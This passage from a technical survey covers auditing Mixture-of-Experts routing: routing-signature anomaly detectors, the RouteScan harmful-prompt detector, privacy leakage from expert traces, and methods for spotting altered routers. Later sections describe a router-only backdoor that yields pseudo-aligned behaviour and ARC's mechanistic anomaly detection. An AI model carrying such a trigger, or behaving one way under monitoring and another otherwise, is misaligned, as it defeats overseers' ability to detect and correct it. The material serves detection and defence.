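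The models may judge a step partly by the information about correctness in their routing, but the swap could also just make them less certain, pushing both verdicts towards the middle. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers kept one text fixed and gave it router scores from another problem, first from a correct step and then from a wrong one. If the models used the information about correctness, the wrong step's scores should have made them more likely to answer "incorrect".

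This happened clearly in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b. The same comparison gave a clear result in eight models when the researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer, so the test could detect such an effect. The router scores seem to reflect information that the model mostly uses through other parts of the computation. A detector can still use that information, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the routing caused the error.

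### Paths in dense models

A path in a dense model consists of the most influential parts, which are not always the most active ones. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a sheepdog photo for which the most active neuron was one that detects balls.

Also in 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed a method for image classifiers. The layers of these networks produce channels, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the image. The method multiplies every channel by an adjustable number, its control gate $\lambda$. All gates start at 1. For a single image $x$, the method then looks for gates that keep the network's prediction but are mostly zero:

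$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x; \lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

The first term penalises changes to the original prediction $f(x)$, and the second penalises large gates. After 30 rounds of adjustment, the channels whose gates are still above zero form the critical data routing path.

In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average. When Wang and colleagues switched off the most important 1% of the channels on each path (0.13% of all channels), accuracy fell by about 34%, so the path was important to the prediction. However, the method can also make the channels it keeps stronger than they were originally. It finds a smaller network that gives the same answer, but the full network may have reached that answer differently.

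An early use of recorded paths was to detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Wang and colleagues found that an altered image's path starts to diverge from the original's in the middle layers. In later layers, it resembles the usual path for the class the network mistakes it for. They trained a classifier on the gate values to tell altered images from unaltered ones.

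Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) objected in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* that finding new gates for every image is slow and produces too many numbers, over 15,000 for one common network. Their method works backwards from the predicted class. For each neuron on the path, it keeps the smallest set of inputs that accounts for at least a chosen share of the neuron's value. For example, if the share is half and four inputs contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1, it keeps the first two.

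The researchers merged the paths of all the training images in a class and measured how much of a new image's path fell inside the merged path. On handwritten digits, the overlap was nearly complete for normal images and usually lower for altered ones. The researchers report better detection than the 2018 method on six kinds of attack, with up to 500 times less computation. According to *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), researchers have since used critical paths to look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave.

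In the method of Qiu and colleagues, a higher share gives a larger path for the same image and run. Two auditors who use different settings can therefore report different paths without either making a mistake, whereas accurate lists of the experts that ran would match.

*Circuit Tracing*, published by researchers at Anthropic in March 2025, introduced attribution graphs for language models. The researchers first train an auxiliary network to imitate the model's feed-forward networks, using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values so they can calculate the direct effect of each feature on later ones. They form a graph from the features and effects, then remove its weakest parts. A person then groups the remaining features by meaning and checks the explanation by suppressing some of those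 features in the original model.

The graph represents whatever the auxiliary network fails to reproduce as error nodes, which contribute to the answer but have no interpretation. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to one earlier word and not another. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. An auditor could spend that time on one disputed sentence but not on every answer from a busy service.

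## Judging whether a request's routing is unusual

A simple detector reduces each trace to a routing signature, compares it with the signatures of ordinary requests, and flags the request as unusual if the similarity falls below a threshold.

### From a trace to an alarm

The auditor begins with the request's expert loads. If $A_{l,i}(x)$ is the load of expert $i$ at layer $l$ for request $x$, Avinash divides it by the total for the layer to get one entry of the signature:

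$$s_{l,i}(x) = \frac{A_{l,i}(x)}{\sum_j A_{l,j}(x)}$$

For OLMoE, the signature is a list of 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. To compare two requests, Avinash calculates the cosine similarity of their signatures in each layer and averages it over the $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{s_l(x) \cdot s_l(y)}{\|s_l(x)\|\, \|s_l(y)\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if both requests divide their tokens among the experts in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no experts in common.

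Suppose a model has one MoE layer with four experts and routes each token to two of them. On average, 30% of an ordinary request's assignments go to each of experts 1 and 2, and 20% go to each of experts 3 and 4. Two new requests arrive with ten tokens each, so each has 20 assignments.

| | Expert loads | Signature | Similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.97 |
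| Request B | 2, 3, 5, 10 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.75 |

To set a threshold, the auditor can calculate the similarity for many ordinary requests and find the value that only 1% of them fall below. If that value is 0.85, the detector flags request B. It will also flag about 1% of ordinary requests in future, as long as the traffic stays the same. This procedure sets the rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many harmful or faulty requests the detector will catch, because it uses no examples of them.

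Short requests look less typical by chance alone. If every token picked $k$ of $E$ experts at random, the expected similarity between two requests of $T$ tokens would be roughly

$$\frac{T}{T + E/k - 1}$$

In OLMoE, where $E/k$ is 8, this gives 0.74 for requests of 20 tokens and 0.99 for requests of 1,000. Dividing by the layer total makes the loads of short and long requests comparable in size, but those of short requests remain noisier, so a detector with one threshold for all lengths would flag too many short requests.

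### Routing and the type of task

Avinash tested whether signatures reflect what a request is about. He gave OLMoE 80 prompts, 20 each for programming, mathematics, stories and factual questions, and recorded the routing of each prompt and 32 generated tokens. The signatures of two requests had an average similarity of 0.84 if the requests were of the same type and 0.62 if they were of different types. A simple classifier using only the signatures correctly identified the type of 74 of the 80 prompts (92.5%).

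The similarities varied a lot between pairs, with standard deviations of 0.09 for same-type pairs and 0.17 for different-type pairs. If both groups followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 5% of same-type pairs would flag about two-thirds of different-type pairs. The difference between types was smallest in the early layers and largest around layer 13 of 16.

Load balancing might produce similar signatures regardless of the task, because it pushes all requests towards an even use of experts. As a control, Avinash simulated tokens that choose experts at random, with the same total assignments per layer. The similarity of these simulated requests fell between the two measured averages. By the formula above, random choice gives 0.82 for 32 tokens and 0.85 for 40, so requests of the same type were probably not much more alike than random ones. Requests of different types were much less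 alike than balancing alone would make them, which is stronger evidence that routing depends on the task.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found far less separation between academic subjects. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that they grouped into nine fields, such as physics and law. For each field, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight at each layer. They compared the lists for two fields using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

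The average similarity between two fields' lists of eight experts was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists that differ by one expert have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78, so the lists for two fields differed by less than one expert on average. In the layers the researchers examined most closely, groups of two to five experts, which they call standing committees, received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight.

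The method used by Wang, Xu and colleagues probably makes fields look more alike than individual requests are. They recorded routing at the last token of each question, which may be similar in every subject, and averaged over all the questions in a field. Avinash compared individual requests over all their tokens, and his categories, such as programs and stories, differ in form as well as subject. Both results are plausible if routing depends more on a text's form than on its academic subject.

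Experts that run for almost every request also make cosine similarity less sensitive to differences in routing. Suppose two requests to OLMoE use the same three experts for every token in a layer. Each request divides its other five choices per token evenly among 30 experts, and the two sets of 30 don't overlap. The requests' cosine similarity in that layer is still 0.78, although five of every eight assignments in each request went to experts that the other never used.

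An auditor can reduce this problem by expressing each load as the number of standard deviations from its usual value. A small change in a rarely used expert then counts as much as a large change in a busy one. Avinash standardised the signatures this way for his classifier, but not for the similarity scores. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that specialised terms, such as chemical symbols and financial jargon, go to many different experts depending on context. Standardising could therefore make a harmless question about an obscure topic more likely to raise an alarm.

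### Style, format and the answer still to come

A router gives similar scores to tokens with similar hidden states, because it is a linear map. If $h$ and $h'$ are the hidden states of two tokens and $W$ holds the router's weights, the difference between their scores is limited by the difference between their hidden states:

$$\|Wh - Wh'\| \le \|W\|\, \|h - h'\|$$

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) proves a tighter version of this limit and confirms the pattern in five models. A signature therefore reflects anything that shapes the hidden state, including language and style. But tokens with very different hidden states can select the same experts, so an ordinary signature doesn't guarantee ordinary content.

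To examine the effect of style, the researchers took solutions by 60 AI models to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that received 80% of the assignments. The sets for two solutions had a Jaccard similarity of about 60% when different models answered the same question, about the same when one model answered different questions, and much higher when one model answered the same question twice.

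Who wrote a solution affected its routing about as much as the question did. If an update changes a model's writing style, the new answers may look unusual compared with the old ones even though nothing is wrong. The auditor would need to collect a new baseline after each update.

A prompt's routing also does not reliably predict the routing of the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini three pairs of related prompts, such as requests to explain one concept in plain or in mathematical language. Within each pair, the model used nearly the same experts to process both prompts. While it generated the answers, the similarity stayed high for some pairs and dropped sharply for others. This is only an illustration with three pairs, but it shows that a detector limited to prefill can miss differences that appear later.

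The problem was more extreme in gpt-oss-20b, where a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts in the later layers during prefill. Their routing diverged only when the model began to answer the exam question. The researchers attribute the overlap to the fixed format in which the model starts its answers, and did not find a similar overlap in a model without that reasoning format. A prefill detector for gpt-oss-20b would probably have to rely on earlier layers.

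### Why a rare language can raise an alarm

Language has a larger effect on routing than topic. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, took the same sentences in English and 12 other languages and ran them through four MoE models. They averaged the routing probabilities over each sentence and compared the result with that of the English version, using a normalised form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

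$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \quad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions over experts. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and, unlike the KL divergence, stays the same if $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

For languages the models understood well, routing differed from English mainly in the first and last layers and was similar in the middle. For Bambara, a West African language in which the models scored near chance on a reading test, routing differed in all layers. In OLMoE's middle layers, languages whose routing diverged more from English tended to have lower reading scores, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.95. The correlation was weaker in gpt-oss-20b, at −0.40 to −0.60. Routing for medical and mathematical texts in English also differed from routing for general English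 text, but less than routing for other languages did.

Tokens in non-English texts also tended to go to the same few experts, especially in the last layers. This would affect a detector that looks for unusually concentrated loads. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern, in which languages with little training data depend more on experts that other languages don't use.

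Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 daily requests are in Bambara, and the detector flags the 1,000 requests with the least typical signatures. It could flag all 100 Bambara requests but fewer than 1% of the others, because the baseline contains little Bambara. The detector would then be most likely to flag users whose languages the model handles worst.

A separate baseline for each language would help, but the operator would have to record the language of each request, and rare languages provide little data. With 100 requests in a baseline, a threshold at the lowest 1% depends on a single request. Topics and text formats that are common enough to form their own groups would also need separate baselines, and rare ones will still look unusual.

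### Detecting harmful requests from GPU activity

The most developed detector of this kind is RouteScan, which Lv and colleagues designed for regulators who are not allowed to read prompts. It estimates each expert's load from the number of threads, or parallel strands of work, that the GPU launches for that expert during prefill, since an expert with more tokens needs more threads. The researchers checked this on OLMoE by comparing thread counts from a hardware profiler with loads recorded in software, and all 4,923 measurements lay on a straight line.

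RouteScan normalises these loads within each layer, as Avinash does, and adds four statistics per layer. These include the share of experts that ran at all and the effective number of experts, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the layer's loads:

$$H = -\sum_i s_{l,i} \ln s_{l,i}$$

For request A in the earlier example, all four experts ran, but the effective number is 3.6 because the loads were uneven. The other two statistics measure the gap between these figures. For OLMoE, this gives a list of 1,088 numbers per request.

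RouteScan then uses labelled examples to find which numbers best separate harmful from harmless requests. It favours numbers that show a consistent difference between the two across several datasets, since a difference that appears in only one may reflect that dataset's wording. A logistic regression calculates a weighted sum of the selected numbers and converts it to a probability, which serves as the request's risk score. RouteScan flags requests that score 0.5 or more.

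Lv and colleagues tested the detector on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen1.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b, using two types of GPU, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 5880. They took harmful prompts from published safety benchmarks and made a harmless twin of each by replacing only the harmful words. In each test, they trained the detector on all but one of the benchmarks and evaluated it on the remaining one. The table gives the range over the eight combinations of model and GPU.

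| Benchmark left out of training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.964–0.9985 | 92.5–98.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.967–0.986 | 89.8–95.5% |
| HarmBench | 0.981–0.993 | 88.8–94.5% |
| CatHarmfulQA | 0.919–0.982 | 84.6–92.5% |

These are strong results for a detector that doesn't use the text. The twins make the test harder in one respect, because the detector can't rely on differences in length or sentence structure. But they are the only harmless requests in the test, and Lv and colleagues don't report how the detector handles ordinary traffic, such as long documents, computer code or questions in Bambara.

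They also tested jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's safety training. After training on one jailbreak method, the detector recognised harmful requests that used two others, with AUROCs of 0.954 or higher. But the harmless requests in this test had no wrapper, so the detector may have learned to recognise the wrapper instead of the harmful request. A better test would include harmless requests in the same wrappers.

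The published tests treat each request separately, and Lv and colleagues do not discuss batching. When an engine batches requests, an expert's thread count covers all of them. If a 50-token harmful prompt shared a pass of 8,192 tokens with other requests, it would account for only 0.6% of the expert assignments. The operator could process audited requests one at a time, which would be considerably slower, or have the serving engine record the loads of each request, which would make the thread counts unnecessary.

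### Known harms and unknown anomalies

RouteScan recognises requests that resemble labelled examples of harm, not requests that are unusual in general. Another of the researchers' experiments shows how different these tasks are. They plotted harmful prompts and their twins with UMAP, which places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map without using labels, and the two groups largely overlapped. They then used linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the direction that best separates the groups. This gave an F1 score of 0.892. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

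A detector that only looked for outliers would therefore have missed most of these harmful prompts. This is partly because Lv and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a twin that shares nearly all its words, so most of the variation in routing comes from differences between pairs. Harmful requests in real traffic might stand out more, but a fluent harmful question may still have an entirely ordinary signature.

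Some signals can indicate unfamiliar input without labelled examples of it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts and found that routers gave their top expert a lower probability on average. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested the more realistic task of telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. It reports an AUROC of 0.679 for the entropy of an ordinary router's expert probabilities, and 0.786 for a modified router that measures how much its scores vary over repeated randomised runs. Both are well below RouteScan's results with labels, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

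With labels, researchers can also train detectors for problems other than harmful requests. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained a classifier to detect false statements in a model's answers, using signals from the routers, experts, attention and hidden states. Another language model labelled the false passages for training. The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 for whole answers and 0.76 for single tokens. Because it combines all these signals, the figures don't show how much the routing contributed.

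### A smaller difference in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a university course project, found only a modest difference in routing between harmful and harmless requests. Siddiky gave Mixtral 8x7B ten prompts of each kind and compared the average normalised load of each of its 256 experts (eight in each of 32 layers). The average load was 0.125, and for 216 experts the two groups differed by less than 0.05. Of the other 40, 22 had a higher load for harmless prompts and 18 for harmful ones.

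With ten prompts per group, some of these 40 differences could be due to chance or to the topics of a few prompts. Siddiky also chose the 0.05 cutoff after looking at the data and didn't use the loads to classify new prompts.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with RouteScan's, because a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose harmful requests raise the load on each of 100 experts by 0.3 standard deviations. If the loads are normally distributed, any one of them would give an AUROC of only 0.58. If they also vary independently, their sum would shift by 3 of its own standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98. Real loads aren't independent, so the gain would be smaller, but comparing experts one at a time can still greatly understate how much information the loads carry together.

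Mixtral may also be poorly suited to this purpose. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe its experts as unusually unspecialised, and suggest that its developers created them by copying parts of a dense model. Mixtral also has fewer experts per layer than OLMoE, so its loads contain less detail.

### What routing adds to the text

The prompt and the model's weights determine the routing during prefill, apart from rounding and any rules that depend on the batch. In principle, someone with the text and the model could therefore reproduce any information the routing contains about a request. An auditor who is allowed to read the prompt would probably start with a text classifier. Lv and colleagues don't compare RouteScan with one, so it is unclear how much accuracy a regulator loses by using thread counts instead.

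Routing is more useful for questions about the model, because text alone may not show that the model was processing unfamiliar material, that a machine was faulty or that someone had altered the router. Privacy is the other main reason to use routing, but how much it protects privacy depends on how much detail the record contains.

A full trace offers almost no privacy. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from the experts chosen for each token. It recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages of web text, and a simpler network recovered 63.1%. Adding noise to the traces reduced recovery but didn't prevent it. An operator should therefore protect a full trace as carefully as the prompt.

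Expert loads reveal less because they combine all the tokens and discard their order. Lv and colleagues trained an attacker to use the thread counts to reconstruct medical prompts based on synthetic clinical notes. It recovered none of the exact names, dates, identifiers or clinical values. A language model that checked 54 of the reconstructions for paraphrased facts also found none.

The researchers then tried to predict three general attributes directly: whether a condition was recent, whether it was severe, and whether the prompt concerned cancer. On types of scenario that the attacker hadn't trained on, the AUROC was below 0.45 for both recency and severity, which is worse than guessing, and 0.746 for cancer. When the attacker was at least 90% confident that a prompt concerned cancer, it was right about 52% of the time, compared with a base rate of 31% across all prompts. This signal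 is too weak to establish a person's diagnosis, but it could help someone select likely cancer patients from a large set of requests.

One attacker's failure doesn't prove that the loads are safe. Nuriyev and Kulp's results improved greatly with a better model, and attacks on loads could improve in the same way. Short requests are especially exposed, since the loads of a one-token prompt are identical to its trace. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) also lists aggregated expert counts among the records that might reveal whether a text was in a model's private training data.

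RouteScan's success is also a reason for caution, because the method is not limited to harmful requests. A regulator with suitable labelled examples could try to train the same kind of detector to find questions about a political movement or an illness. Rules about which detectors a regulator may train would therefore matter as much as rules about which data the operator hands over.

### Why most alarms would be false

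Three rates determine what share of a detector's alarms is correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the detector flags a fraction $d$ of the harmful ones and $f$ of the harmless ones, the share is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful and the detector catches 90% of them, but its false-alarm rate is now 10%. Among 100,000 requests, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes with the false-alarm rate if the detector still catches 90% of harmful requests.

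| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 requests | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

RouteScan's false-alarm rates ranged from under 1% to about 22%, judging by the published scores and assuming each test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The highest rate was for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on the A6000, tested on HarmBench. The detector caught nearly every harmful prompt there and ranked the prompts well (AUROC 0.987), but the threshold of 0.5, which the researchers had calibrated on the other benchmarks, was too low. An auditor would have the same problem whenever the traffic changed.

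Showing that a false-alarm rate is low enough also takes a lot of data. If a detector flags none of 200 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 harmless requests with no alarms. These requests would have to come from real traffic, since the harmless counterparts of harmful prompts are not typical of what people ask.

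An operator could use the alarms to decide which requests to record in full or pass to a second detector. If a text classifier also caught 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, it would reduce the 10,080 alarms in the example to about 181, of which 81 would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because the same odd text may cause errors in both. Users may also learn to word harmful requests in ways that evade such detectors.

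Repeated alarms from one customer can be stronger evidence than a single alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a customer who sends 50 harmless requests should trigger about five alarms, and 20 alarms would be very unlikely by chance. But if the customer always writes in Bambara, the same unfamiliar routing could trigger an alarm every time. The auditor would have to compare the customer's routing with that of harmless requests in Bambara before treating the pattern as suspicious.

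## Detecting a model whose router has been altered

An altered router can misdirect every request, or only those that contain a particular phrase, whereas an odd request affects only its own trace. Someone may have changed the router on purpose, or a failed update or corrupted memory may have damaged it. Comparing traces from different requests may not reveal the problem, because they all come from the same altered model. The auditor needs a trusted copy for comparison, a version of the model whose origin and training are known.

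An auditor who has both sets of weights can compare the files to see whether anything changed, without running either copy. Running a model is useful when the operator hands over only routing records, or when the weights differ for a declared reason, such as compression, and the auditor wants to know what effect the difference has.

### Comparing the two copies

The auditor picks a fixed set of texts that covers the languages, subjects and formats the service handles, and saves the exact token IDs. Both copies of the model then process these tokens as prompts, so that they are compared on the same text. For each layer, the auditor divides each expert's load by the total load of all experts in that layer.

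*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a paper on how adaptation changes language models, compares two sets of loads by their routing displacement, the fraction of assignments that would have to move to restore the original loads. If $u_{l,i}$ is expert $i$'s share at layer $l$ in the trusted copy and $\tilde{u}_{l,i}$ is its share in the deployed copy, this fraction is

$$D_l = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |\tilde{u}_{l,i} - u_{l,i}|$$

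Suppose four experts have shares of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 in the trusted copy, and 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 in the deployed one. The displacement is 0.10, because a tenth of the assignments would have to move from expert 4 back to expert 2.

Changes can cancel out in these totals. If 100 tokens move from expert 1 to expert 2 and another 100 move the other way, the displacement is zero. An auditor with full traces can avoid this by comparing the selected experts token by token. *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) does this with the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of experts, averaged within each layer.

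Rounding alone will cause some differences, so the auditor also has to measure how much the trusted copy's routing varies between runs. The best way is to run it several times with different batch sizes, on the same engine and type of GPU as the deployed copy. Using other software would add noise that could hide a real change. Ma and colleagues compared two programs and found that about 10% of router decisions differed between them.

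Setting a separate threshold for each layer would cause too many false alarms. If each of 48 layers independently had a 1% chance of exceeding its threshold by chance, at least one would do so in 38% of comparisons. The auditor can instead record the largest displacement in any layer for each trusted run, and use those values to set one threshold for the whole model.

A changed router also alters the hidden states that later routers receive, so the first layer above the threshold is the best place to start looking. That layer's router may still be intact, however. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that a frozen router's scores can move because the representations reaching it have shifted. To separate these causes, the auditor can run the deployed copy's router on the trusted copy's hidden states. If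 it then chooses the same experts as the trusted copy, the change lies earlier in the model.

### Innocent reasons for a difference

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, is probably the most common innocent cause. According to *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), 4-bit weights take about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones, so a 30-billion-parameter MoE model fits on one 80 GB GPU instead of two.

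*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured how compression affects routing in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaving the routers at 16 bits and compressing the rest. At 4 bits, the set of selected experts still changed in 40% to 57% of router decisions. This happened because most decisions are close, with 62% to 79% of routing margins below 0.1. But giving the 4-bit models the original router scores removed only 7% to 15% of the changes in their predictions.

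Quantisation mostly swaps experts with similar scores. *EAC-MoE* (2025) found that, after 2-bit quantisation, 95.9% of the experts that dropped out of the selection still ranked in the top 16. If a deployed copy often selects an expert that the trusted copy ranks near the bottom, quantisation is a less likely explanation. Swaps between experts with similar scores don't rule out tampering, because someone could alter a router so that only near-ties change.

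Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can also change routing. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning shifts routing significantly, while its proposed method barely changes routing and instead changes what the experts compute. Comparing routes would therefore miss much of that method's effect on the model. Even safety training can bias a model's router, according to *RASA* (2026).

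The size of the shift varies widely. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a new training method changed the top-ranked expert for 13.62% of tokens, but only 7.08% of the experts in the top eight. The shift was much larger in *AME-TS* (2026), which studied MoE models that forecast time series. During fine-tuning, a standard model's agreement with its initial routing fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. *SAME* (2026), a paper on training one model on a series of tasks, found that routing drifted less in early layers than in deep ones. A shift that is ordinary at layer 40 may therefore be suspicious at layer 2.

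A change confined to the router doesn't prove tampering either. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* reports retraining only the last layer's router to improve mathematics results.

Load balancing is meant to prevent expert collapse, a training failure in which the router sends most tokens to a few experts. *From Pseudo-Balancing to True Specialization* (Hou, Hou et al.) describes how balancing can also send the same input to different experts at different points in training, so two healthy checkpoints may route it differently.

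Displacement shows that loads have moved, but not whether they have become more concentrated. For that, *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* uses the busiest expert's share and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all loads are equal. For $E$ experts, it is

$$G_l = \frac{1}{2E} \sum_i \sum_j |u_{l,i} - u_{l,j}|$$

Shares of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give 0.25, and a collapsed layer with shares of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 0.53.

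The table lists the pattern an auditor might expect from each cause and a way to check it. These patterns are only a guide, since two causes can occur together.

| Cause | Likely pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Many swaps between close-scoring experts, on all texts | Quantise the trusted copy in the same way and compare again |
| Fine-tuning | Shifts that are often larger in deep layers | Compare with the checkpoint saved after the declared training |
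| Expert collapse | A few experts gain load on nearly all texts | Follow the Gini coefficient across checkpoints |
| Damaged router | Wide-margin changes that start at one layer, on many texts | Reload the original weights and rerun |
| Planted trigger | Little or no change on ordinary texts | Compare the traces of real requests |

The first two checks depend on the operator disclosing exactly how it modified the model. If the auditor applies the same modification to the trusted copy and the copy still differs from the operator's model by more than the noise, the operator still has to explain the remaining difference.

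### A trigger that works through the router

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows that changing the routers alone can plant hidden behaviour. A pseudo-aligned model behaves as intended in training or monitoring but differently on other inputs. The researchers froze every expert in OLMoE and fine-tuned the routers on contaminated data, so that inputs with a trigger produced a target behaviour. The model's accuracy on clean inputs stayed the same.

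Across eight training runs with different random seeds, triggered inputs produced the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time. The researchers then identified the experts that the routers selected unusually often for triggered inputs. Masking these experts at every MoE layer, so that the routers couldn't select them, reduced the rate to about 23%. Masking comparable experts as a control had little effect, so the drop wasn't just from disturbing the model. When the researchers masked the experts one layer at a time or intervened on their outputs, they traced most of the effect to a single expert in layer 2.

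An integrity check of only the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, would have missed this alteration. The remaining 23% shows that removing the suspicious experts didn't fully repair the model.

The researchers also audited the uncontaminated model and found that the trigger-sensitive route to the expert already existed but didn't drive the output. The contaminated training made use of this existing preference in the router. Because the experts were frozen, the new behaviour must have come from how often the routers selected the expert, how much weight they gave it, or which other experts they combined it with.

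This makes detection harder, because even an auditor who had the trigger might see little difference between the copies if they compared only the expert numbers at layer 2. Comparing gate weights could reveal more, and masking the expert in both copies would show whether the output depends on it. The evidence comes from one fairly small model with a trigger the researchers planted, so it shows that such an alteration is possible, but not that it is common or always takes this form.

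### Why ordinary tests can miss a trigger

A router can behave normally on every test text and still respond to a trigger that none of them contains. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an auditor can't try all 125 trillion three-token phrases. A larger set of ordinary texts makes the comparison more sensitive to general drift, but it hardly improves the chance of including the trigger.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation working on AI safety theory, distinguishes two tasks. In the first, the defender sees the triggered input and must recognise it as an attack. In the second, the defender has only the model "at rest" and must work out whether it contains a backdoor. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) predicts that the first task will be "radically easier".

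Production logs can turn the second task into the first if someone uses the trigger while logging is on. The auditor runs the logged tokens through the trusted copy and compares that copy's routes with the recorded ones. This is more precise than looking for unusual routing signatures, because both copies process the same text. A prompt in Bambara may have an unusual signature compared with English prompts, but this method flags it only if the two copies route it differently.

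The auditor can then group the requests by the layer and expert where the first wide-margin difference occurs. If 50 requests diverge at the same expert and share a phrase, that phrase is a candidate trigger. The auditor can add it to ordinary prompts to test whether it changes the model's behaviour. To test whether the route is responsible, the auditor can mask the expert and compare the effect with that of masking other experts.

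This works only if the operator kept both the tokens and the full traces. A log of only near-ties would omit the wide-margin choices that matter most here, and a 1% random sample would probably miss a trigger that only a few requests contained.

### Flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a broader approach that also applies to dense models. It aims to flag an output when the model produced it through an unusual internal process, even if the input and output both look normal. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu developed the idea at ARC as part of research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

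ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model might predict the same image of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposed finding an explanation of why the model makes this prediction in trusted cases, then checking whether the same explanation holds for a new case. Unlike an ordinary outlier detector, which detects unusual inputs, this method detects unusual processing inside the model.

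The theoretical version doesn't exist yet. In a more recent post, an ARC researcher, writing personally, calls it "mostly on the back burner" and says nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is still working on the explanations the theoretical version would need. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%.

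The research group EleutherAI tested simpler statistical methods on models fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named Bob. The group trained a detector on only easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could pick out Bob questions among harder ones. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.95, but it could have succeeded by detecting the name alone. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes a version with many names, some of which appeared only in the test. In that version, the best detector trained only on trusted data averaged 0.87.

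That result came from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a hidden state $h$ is from the trusted average $\mu$, allowing for how much hidden states normally vary in each direction:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

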